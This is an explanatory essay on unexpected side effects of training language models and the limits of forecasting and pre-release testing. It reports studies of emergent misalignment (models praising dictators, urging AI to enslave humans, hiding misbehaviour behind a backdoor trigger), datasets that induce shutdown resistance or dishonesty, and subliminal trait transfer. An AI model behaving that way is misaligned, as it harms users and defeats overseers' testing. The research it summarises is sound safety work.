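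A language model gets the equivalent of noon messages all day long, since people can ask it anything.

### The goblins

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1, then the newest model in ChatGPT, was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI investigated its verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to check for those words too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not look especially alarming, because a word can become nearly three times as common and still be rare, and a single "goblin" in a metaphor is harmless.

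With GPT-5.4, a few months later, the creatures became hard to ignore. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities at the time, and one of them, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. A Nerdy response therefore contained, on average,

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

times as many goblins as a response in any other style.

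The instruction to be playful explained some of this. To explain the rest, OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning (the stage of training that uses rewards) that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. One reward, which the company had designed to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out. It gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, whereas a reward unaffected by these words would do so in about half.

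That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instruction. Yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instruction. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from one setting to the other. The inference is reasonable, though the parallel rise could also have come from another part of training that favoured the words everywhere. Repeating the training without the reward would have been a stronger test.

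Reused data probably strengthened the habit. Developers often use a model's outputs as examples for later fine-tuning. Once a reward has made creature metaphors more common, more of these examples contain them, and fine-tuning on the examples makes the metaphors more common again, even without a further reward. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and unusually many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

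GPT-5.5 had the same habit because OpenAI had started training it before finding the cause. The company withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 never offered Nerdy, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Staff noticed this as soon as they tried the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company instructed the model to stop. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction, which bans mentioning the creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request.

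OpenAI could have foreseen that rewarding a playful style would produce some mannerisms, and engineers already knew that habits from reinforcement learning can spread beyond the setting that rewarded them. But nobody predicted that ChatGPT would start mentioning goblins so often. The rise in the word, its link to Nerdy, the bias in the reward and the state of the fine-tuning data were all discovered after people had started noticing the creatures in ChatGPT's answers. The comparison that exposed the reward would have been just as easy to run before the launch, but only for someone who already knew to check for the word "goblin".

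### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

A side effect of training can be much less related to the training data than goblins are to a playful personality. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes an experiment that Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported in February 2025 and later published in *Nature*. The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and does not mention the security hole. Then they asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. In about 20% of its answers it praised dictators, wrote that AI should enslave humans, or gave a bored user suggestions that could kill. The original GPT-4o never did this. The team named the effect emergent misalignment.

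Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. The effect did not appear when the examples answered the same requests with secure code. It also did not appear when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for educational purposes, even though the assistant's responses were identical to those in the main experiment. The effect therefore depended on the context in which the assistant supplied the insecure code. A smaller set of 500 different examples produced little misalignment. In another version, the examples contained insecure code only when the request included a certain trigger. The resulting model behaved normally unless the request contained the trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

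Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various results would be, and the researchers rated the actual results highly surprising. This is better evidence than most claims of surprise because the ratings came before hindsight could affect them.

As with the spam filter, more than one rule fits the examples. "Put security holes in code" and "harm the user whenever possible" both fit all 6,000, but they lead to different answers to a bored user. The second rule doesn't fit the educational version, because the users there got what they had asked for. However, luck alone does not seem to determine which rule a model learns. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work showing that models learn the broad rule more easily than the narrow one. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice using several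 learning-rate schedules. None of the resulting models learned the advice equally well while behaving much better elsewhere.

One explanation for this preference is that the model already contains something like a villainous persona. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Good advice on the same subjects did not produce it. The effect also appeared when they rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, even though a reward carries far less information than a written example. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into components that people can sometimes interpret. One component, which they labelled a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined.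 Adding it to the activity of the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed the misalignment. These interventions provide stronger evidence than a correlation would. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues looked for the origin of similar components in four open models by searching a million web documents from a pretraining collection. The search led them to stories about villains and domination.

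If training amplifies a character that is already there, prompting the model to play that character should make the amplification unnecessary. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and left it out when they used the finished model. The model still learned to write insecure code, but the broad misbehaviour almost vanished. They argue that the instruction already accounts for the bad behaviour in the examples, so there is less pressure during training to change the model in general. The request for educational material may have worked in the same way. Telling a model trained this way "You write insecure code" can still bring out malicious answers on other subjects.

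Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the villain and put the effect down to similarity. They ran each model before fine-tuning, recorded its internal activity on the training prompts and took the average, *c*. For a new prompt with activity *a*, they defined the distance as

1 − cos(*a*, *c*)

which is 0 when the two point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. After fine-tuning, prompts at a smaller distance drew more evil answers. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect match. Models that had merely received an instruction to play an evil character showed no such pattern. The form of the data mattered as well: with the same content, examples written as code caused on average only about half as much misalignment as examples written as advice.

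The correlation of −0.73 cannot be used to predict how the model will answer a particular question, because Li and colleagues calculated it from the averages of groups of up to 20 prompts, at whichever layer of the network gave the best result. The two explanations also seem less opposed than the paper suggests, since a villainous component could exist and still respond most strongly to prompts that resemble the training data.

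The effect is less general than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but pointed out that the 20% came from eight questions the original team picked afterwards for their interesting answers. On the 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein also fine-tuned twelve open models on insecure code. Only two became misaligned consistently, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Three others became misaligned with one random seed but not with another, much like the two spam filters.

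They also saved copies of the models during training. On average, a model had acquired 93% of the skill of writing insecure code before the misalignment appeared. In five of the seven affected runs, they could have stopped training early enough to avoid the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill. This is limited reassurance, because insecure code is a fairly weak trigger. Wang and colleagues got more misalignment from bad advice, and Li and colleagues produced the effect in models with 14 to 32 billion weights.

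Measurements of misalignment are unreliable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that the reported rate depends on which model judges the answers and where the researchers set the threshold, and that misalignment is hard to separate from a general loss of ability after fine-tuning. *Position* (2026), a critique of research in this area, reports that a model fine-tuned on odd but harmless tastes in art gave 54 misaligned answers out of 918 coherent ones, or 5.9%. Another team had measured 4.0% after training on deliberately bad code. A rate of a few percent is therefore poor evidence that a model became malicious because of malicious training data.

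### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A careful reader could at least find the security holes in the insecure code. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect, which they called subliminal learning, where a reader would find nothing at all. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment and set out its steps:

1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love cats and think about them all the time.
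2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers, and a filter throws out any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A "student", which is a copy of the same model without the instruction about cats, undergoes fine-tuning on 10,000 of these lists.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

The student often names the teacher's animal far more than it did before. When that animal was the wolf, the share of answers that mentioned it rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with the settings that worked best under the model's usual instructions.

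Cloud and colleagues explained this by the fact that teacher and student start from the same weights. A simplified version of the argument uses a model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, written *w*·*x*. Suppose that acquiring a love of cats changes the teacher's weights from *w* to *w* + *d*. On any input *x*, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by *d*·*x*. A training step with learning rate *η* changes the student's weights by *η*(*d*·*x*)*x*, and the part of this change that lies along *d* is proportional to

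*η*(*d*·*x*)²

Because a square is never negative, a training step either moves the student in the same direction as the teacher's change or has no effect along that direction, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different weights *u*, the expression becomes *η*[(*w* − *u*)·*x* + *d*·*x*](*d*·*x*), which can be negative, so a step may move the student in the opposite direction. A further obstacle in real networks is that the same weight may serve different functions in two networks that started differently.

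The original team found no transfer between models with independent starting points, which fits the theory. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since found some in small models with 160 million weights. They counted how many students came to favour the teacher's animal more than every control student did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students passed this test, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among those that passed. When the two shared their starting weights but had seen the pretraining data in a different order, 47% passed, with a median gain of 6 points. With different starting weights and a different order, 19% passed, with a median gain of 0.8 points. A shared start seems to make the effect much larger without being necessary for it.

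Tang and colleagues also replaced the numbers in the lists with random ones, keeping only how often each number had appeared in the teacher's answers. These lists still passed on between 40% and 92% of the preference in the small models, and between 5% and 36% in models with about a billion weights. At least part of the signal is therefore how often each number appears. Anyone could count this, but nobody would infer a preference for cats from the counts.

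Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, and that it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues still got transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model. Until somebody reconciles these results, a developer who trains one model on another's output can't assume that removing every mention of a trait from that output will prevent the trait from transferring.

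### Small changes to the input

How often a student showed its new preference also depended on the standing instructions it received before the question. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers was given the same instructions as during fine-tuning. When Nief and colleagues left those instructions out, it mentioned wolves in only 12.9%.

Image recognition supplied the classic demonstration of this kind of sensitivity. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that they could alter a photograph so slightly that people saw no difference, and yet a network that had recognised it correctly would now take it for something else. Such images are called adversarial examples. They exist partly because small changes add up. A small colour photograph consists of about 150,000 numbers. Suppose a model multiplies each one by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. An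 attacker who knows the weights can shift every number by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the total, which then goes up by

150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15

Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change the total by only about 0.04. Real networks are more complicated, but they often behave similarly when the changes are very small. A tester who adds random noise to photographs could therefore conclude that a network is very stable even though an attacker could easily fool it.

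Developers can make a network harder to fool by including adversarial examples in its training, but this protects best against the kinds of alteration they thought to include. Ordinary users are unlikely to produce an adversarial image by accident. Accidents are more likely with language models because people word the same request in many ways. Li and colleagues found that rephrasing a prompt or adding random tokens to it changed how evil a misaligned model's answers were. Their distance measure did not predict these changes, but a more detailed measure that they fitted to each training dataset predicted them fairly well.

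### How much of this people can forecast

Most training does roughly what its developers intend. Graham's filter caught spam, and the model trained on insecure code learned to write insecure code. Researchers also chose many of the datasets above because they cause trouble. Training on good advice or secure code generally left the models as well behaved as before, or nearly so.

The evidence on ordinary human writing is more mixed. Wang and colleagues found that training on it caused broad misalignment only if the model was slightly misaligned to begin with or became slightly incoherent. But Zhang and colleagues found some misalignment after training on chemistry answers that people had posted on a public forum. The most downvoted answers had a larger effect, but even the most upvoted ones caused some misalignment.

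Some side effects have also become easier to forecast now that researchers know what to look for. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 5,000 questions of the form "Will fine-tuning this model on this dataset noticeably increase this failure?", covering failures such as deception and flattery. The answer was yes in about 22% of the test cases. Leading language models did little better than guessing when they read the data and gave a probability. The researchers then had a model rate how strongly and how broadly each dataset pushed towards misbehaviour, and combined these ratings with how often each failure had occurred in other models. Given one case where the failure appeared and one where it did not, this method rates the first as more likely to fail about 80% of the time.

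The method's average squared error was 0.134. A forecaster who knew only the overall rate of 22%, and predicted it every time, would have scored 0.22 × 0.78 ≈ 0.172. The method improves on that but leaves most of the uncertainty unresolved.

Forecasts of the size of an effect can also be far off. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) presents a method for predicting such changes without fine-tuning the model. In one case it predicted that a model would express a hidden preference for pandas 23.2% of the time, but the actual figure was 63.4%. Simpler methods, which searched the data for suspicious words or meanings, had predicted zero. On another model the forecast still took 449 seconds of computing, just under a fifth of the 2,519 seconds needed for the fine-tuning itself.

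People are poor at predicting how innocent-looking training data will change a model. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic search that found 6,575 ordinary-looking datasets that change a model's behaviour in some unrelated way. For example, a model trained on one set of everyday questions and answers responds to criticism with repeated apologies. The team showed 64 of the datasets to 21 machine-learning researchers and asked which of eight behaviours each dataset would cause. Random guessing would have been right half the time, since most datasets caused several of the behaviours. The participants were right 63% of the time, and a leading language model was right 86% of the time.

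The model's lead over the human experts is smaller than it looks. When it missed the behaviour that a dataset was meant to cause, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets also happened to cause. Giving that answer every time would have scored slightly better than the human experts did. The datasets were also unusually hard to predict, because the search had selected them for that, and many of the effects were modest.

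Similar things happen in real products. Ye and colleagues mention that Anthropic used material on business skills to train its model Claude Opus 4.7. After the release, the company found that this material had made the model more dishonest and left it out when training the next version.

Most of these forecasters had been told which behaviours to consider, which developers often are not. When Ye and colleagues instead asked a leading model to suggest four possible side effects of each dataset without a list to choose from, none of the four resembled the intended behaviour at all in 19% of cases. Even a good suggestion may be too vague to act on. A forecaster who had seen OpenAI's reward for nerdy playfulness in 2025 might well have correctly predicted more whimsical metaphors, but the people checking the model would still not have known to search for "goblin".

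## Forecasting what a larger model will be able to do

Training a leading language model takes months and costs a great deal, so developers want to know in advance how it will turn out, mainly what it will be able to do. Whether it will pick up unwanted habits like the goblins is a separate question. Developers can forecast a model's loss very well, but they have much more trouble predicting which abilities a model with that loss will have.

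### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and found that the loss fell smoothly as they added weights, training data or computing power. According to *Scaling Laws*, a chapter of an online textbook, the loss follows a nearly straight line over many orders of magnitude on a graph with two logarithmic axes.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a widely used formula for the curve in 2022:

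*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*L* is the loss, *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. Researchers find *E*, *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* by fitting the formula to the results of smaller training runs. Hoffmann's team got 1.69, 406.4, 410.7, 0.34 and 0.28. A model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens should therefore have a loss of about

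1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Training a model with ten times as many weights on ten times as many tokens takes about 100 times as much computing power and lowers the loss to about 1.81. Another hundredfold increase in computing power lowers it to only about 1.75. If computing power grows at a steady percentage rate and nothing else changes, the loss should therefore fall more slowly over time.

OpenAI used a curve of this kind to forecast the loss of GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Its formula had only one input, the computing power *C*:

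*L*(*C*) = *c* + *aC*^(−*b*)

Here *c* is the floor, and *a* and *b* are positive constants. The company fitted them to small models trained with the same methods as GPT-4 and at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and tested it on code from the company's own codebase that was not in the training data. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the curve.

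The forecast was a real prediction in practice, since it came early and cost a tiny fraction of what it cost to train the model. But it depended on keeping the method the same. If researchers find a better network design or a better mix of training texts, the constants change and they have to fit the curve again.

### What the loss leaves out

Because the loss is an average, a large change in one ability may hardly affect it. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a new model gives the right answer a probability of 90% where the old one gave it 1%. The loss on those tokens falls from 4.61 to 0.11, but the average loss falls by only

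(4.61 − 0.11) ÷ 10,000 = 0.00045

The new model can do arithmetic that the old one could not, but the difference would be smaller than the usual error in a forecast.

Even the loss on a test question does not determine whether a model answers it correctly. For example, a model might give the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. It picks that answer if it gives the other three options 0.2 each, but picks a wrong one if it gives one of them 0.5 and the other two 0.05 each. The loss on the right answer is 0.92 in both cases. To forecast the score, a researcher also has to forecast how the model will divide probability among the wrong options.

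OpenAI tried to forecast one of GPT-4's abilities, writing short programs. It grouped the problems in a standard test by difficulty and extrapolated from the success rates of models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The forecasts were fairly accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, where a new ability would have been most visible, because smaller models solved them too rarely to show a trend.

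On another test, the trend across earlier models would have led to the wrong forecast. Each question described a bet and how it turned out, then asked whether the person had been right to take it given the odds. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, apparently because they were more easily misled by the outcome, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

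In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion-weight version got 8% right and the 175-billion-weight version got 80%. That same year, Jason Wei and colleagues collected many such cases and called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argued that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

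Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the way researchers keep score. The usual score for an addition is all or nothing, so an answer with one wrong digit counts the same as nonsense. Suppose, for simplicity, that every answer has three digits and that the model gets each one right independently. Success rates of 1%, 8% and 80% then correspond to an accuracy per digit of

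0.01^(1/3) ≈ 22%, 0.08^(1/3) ≈ 43% and 0.80^(1/3) ≈ 93%

which is a much steadier climb. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's sudden improvement in arithmetic became gradual. They also looked at the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests and found that more than 92% appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which give no partial credit. Finally, they produced "emergent" abilities at will in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough score.

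The effect grows with the length of the task. If a task has ten steps and all of them must be right, the chance of success is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power:

| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

At an accuracy of 0.50 per step, the model would complete about one task in a thousand. On a test with 200 tasks it would most likely score zero, and an observer might conclude that it lacked the ability altogether.

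Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a sharp jump on a graph is weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model. Their work is also useful to forecasters, who can measure how well a model does on individual steps and see an improvement coming long before the model starts to complete whole tasks.

But people who use a model care about whole tasks. A program with one bad line in ten may not run, and a payment with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account. For these users, the jump from 11% to 90% is real, even if the underlying improvement is smooth.

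Forecasters also have to predict the smooth curve very precisely. In a task of 100 independent steps, 98% accuracy per step gives a success rate of 13%, and 99% gives 37%. An error of one percentage point in the per-step forecast can therefore change the predicted success rate by a factor of almost three. Real steps are not independent. An agent that detects its own mistakes can do much better than this calculation implies, and one that builds on an early mistake can do worse on every later step.

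Researchers also have to choose a task before they can forecast a model's performance on it. They can give partial credit for addition because they know what a nearly correct sum looks like, but they can't do this for an ability that nobody has thought of testing.

### Forecasting scores on particular tests

Since then, researchers have tried to forecast test scores directly. One approach fits two curves to results from a "ladder" of small models. The first predicts the loss on a test's correct answers from the number of weights and tokens, and the second, which is S-shaped, converts that loss into a percentage of correct answers. Researchers used this approach to forecast the scores of two larger models, with 7 and 13 billion weights, on eight standard tests. The forecasts were within 2 percentage points on four of the tests. On the other four they were off by 6.9 points on average, partly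 because scores on those tests varied a good deal between one saved copy of a model and the next.

Errors in the first stage carry over into the second, so some researchers now leave out the loss and fit a power law directly to the logarithm of the score. Averaging scores across tests also helps. Samir Gadre and colleagues found in 2024 that results on single tests were hard to predict, while the average over dozens of tests followed a clearer trend.

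Training even a series of models of increasing size costs money. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues avoided this expense by using about 100 models that others had already published. They reduced each model's test results to a few underlying measures of ability. Several abilities that had seemed emergent followed smooth S-shaped curves on these measures, and the researchers could predict the results of stronger models from those of weaker ones. The method works only for abilities that some of the weaker models already show to a measurable degree.

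Charlie Snell and colleagues, also in 2024, found a way to predict abilities slightly further ahead. When they fine-tuned models on a task, the ability appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would. They repeated this with different amounts of fine-tuning data, then extrapolated back to no fine-tuning to estimate how strong a model must be to do the task unaided. In some cases this method correctly predicted abilities in models trained with up to four times as much computing power as those they had tested.

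A fourfold increase in scale is small in this field. Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes each of OpenAI's main GPT releases before GPT-5 as roughly 100 times larger than the one before. A method that can forecast the abilities of a model up to four times larger can help a developer during a project, but it gives little warning of what the next generation will do.

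Other forecasters ignore the training altogether and extend a trend over time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task takes a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For a while its estimate was that this length doubled every seven months. As *METR Time Horizons* describes, an update that concentrated on models from 2024 and 2025 put the doubling time at about three and a half months. Over two years, the old rate multiplies the length by

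2^(24/7) ≈ 11

and the new one by

2^(24/3.5) ≈ 116

The two forecasts differ by a factor of more than ten, although they have the same simple form and come from the same kind of data. Even an accurate forecast of task length would not show which tasks of that length a model could do.

### The fall in loss since early 2026

Outsiders had seen little of the leading companies' loss figures until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released measurements going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports them as "log-perplexity", another name for loss. On a set of the company's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. When the company moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it began to solve open problems in mathematics, one after another.

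These differences look small. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. No one could tell from those percentages that the first model could hold a conversation and the last could do original mathematics. Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" which abilities would appear at which loss. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted it.

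The timing of the fall was also a surprise. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Under a standard scaling law, the fall should have gradually slowed if computing power grew steadily.

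Progress along the older line was uneven. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08, but Mowshowitz points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He also relays doubts about the measurements. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so the change could have hidden some progress. The test set is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely.

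If the acceleration is real, fairly ordinary causes could explain it. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, with a smaller contribution from AI that helps to design new models. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user called gw argues that METR should have treated something like this as the default explanation. In gw's account, which gw does not claim to have proved, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then two years of research and unused computing power produced results at about the same time.

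The delay is well supported. According to the publication Transformer, GPT-5 used less computing power for pretraining than GPT-4.5. Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 specialised chips at the start of 2025, and that continuing the old trend would have required at least 200,000 of them for a single training run. Companies had also found cheaper ways to improve their models. Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to return to the earlier trend, which gave outsiders reason to think that growth in pretraining compute would pick up again, but not to expect a particular rate.

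The acceleration in OpenAI's graph does not refute the scaling laws or show that the loss is unpredictable. The scaling laws relate the loss to weights, data and computing power for a given method, while the graph plots it against the date. If a company suddenly spends much more or finds a better method, the loss will fall faster over time even if every model's loss exactly matches its engineers' forecast. To find out whether the forecasts held, one would need to know the computing power used for each model and the loss OpenAI predicted before training it.

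What the acceleration does undermine is the idea that people outside the company can predict the loss a year or two ahead. They would have to forecast budgets, chip supplies and research discoveries, and no scaling law covers those. The unknown floor adds to the difficulty. Suppose that the part of the loss above the floor shrinks in proportion to *C*^(−0.15), where *C* is computing power. If the floor is 0.50, getting from 0.91 to 0.76 by computing power alone takes about 20 times as much of it:

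((0.91 − 0.50) ÷ (0.76 − 0.50))^(1/0.15) ≈ 21

If the loss floor is 0.65, it takes about 300 times as much. OpenAI does not know where the floor is, but expects that smaller drops in loss will bring larger gains in ability near it.

### When the loss and the abilities part ways

The loss measures a base model, before the later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes this a central objection to Pachocki's proposal to use the loss as a speed limit for AI development. Kaplan, who helped discover the scaling laws and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, accepts that the loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But reinforcement learning can add a great deal of ability without changing the loss.

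Kaplan compared the loss of several models with their scores on a capability index, which combines many tests into one number. The Chinese news report IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points more than GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than all three but scores below o1 and o3, so ranking the models by loss would put them in the wrong order. The differences are smaller among Anthropic's models, where three successive versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140.

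According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, while OpenAI's loss was barely changing. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up around then on three of four measures of ability. Progress on the fourth, which used unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, followed a single steady trend. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning had not focused on such tasks. If so, forecasters need to know what a company is training its models to do as well as how much it is spending.

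The mismatch reversed in 2026, when the loss began to fall much faster but the capability indexes stayed on their existing trends. METR researchers suggested in December that this happened because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens (summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). A reasoning model can generate thousands of tokens on a problem before it answers, whereas the loss measures each prediction without that reasoning. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its full reports.

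A steady index is also hard to reconcile with the sudden success in mathematics that OpenAI describes. The indexes may contain too few problems of that difficulty to show it, or the lower loss may have contributed less to the success than Pachocki thinks. Mowshowitz notes that nearly everything about these models improves over time, so when two improvements arrive together, one need not have caused the other. One model at 0.76 is not enough to settle the question. Comparing models with different losses but the same later training would be more informative.

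Pachocki nevertheless extrapolates, expecting further transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. At METR's recent rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in only about half a year. He writes that he does not know what those abilities will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

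## What testing and inspection can establish before release

Developers can run a trained model on thousands of prompts and examine its internal activity before deciding whether to release it, so they no longer have to guess at its abilities from smaller models. Tests measure common failures well, but rare failures are harder to measure, and a model that people use a billion times a day will produce some of them every day.

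### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose a tester runs a model *n* times and sees no failure. If the model really fails at a rate *p*, and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians ask how high *p* could be before a clean record became too unlikely to believe, and they usually draw the line at 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

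After 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.03%, or 1 in 3,300. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that.

Now take a behaviour that occurs once in a million uses. The chance that it turns up at all in 10,000 tests is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

so 99 testers out of 100 would report a clean record. If people then use the model a billion times a day, the behaviour occurs about 1,000 times a day. A thousand stray goblins would hardly matter, but a thousand working recipes for poison gas would. To have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour even once, a tester would need three million tests. A company can manage that for short answers that software can judge. It is much harder when each test is a programming job that takes an agent several hours, or when only a chemist could tell that an answer was dangerous.

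Engineers ran into this limit with conventional programs long ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, describes it for software that people's lives depend on. For the most critical aircraft systems, the usual target is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing this by the 3/*n* rule takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000.

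Butler and Finelli also looked at a popular remedy, in which separate teams each write a version of a program and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. If each of three versions failed once in 10,000 hours, independently of the others, two of them would fail in the same hour only about three times in 100 million hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so the failures may not be independent. Finding out whether they are independent takes about as much testing as measuring the system's reliability directly.

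Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year by asking what a clean record should lead someone to expect. Suppose an observer starts out regarding every failure rate as equally likely, and then sees a program run for *t* hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is

*t*/(*t* + *s*)

An observer who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and about a one-in-a-thousand chance of running another million. Anyone much more confident must have some other reason, such as knowledge of how the program works. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such reasons could support confidence in a rate of one failure per billion hours.

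Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing that a car is at least as safe takes

3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20%, instead of just putting a ceiling on it, would take about 8.8 billion miles.

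In all of these formulas, the number of tests needed depends on how rare the failure is, not on whether a person wrote the program or training produced it.

### A learned driver with a long record

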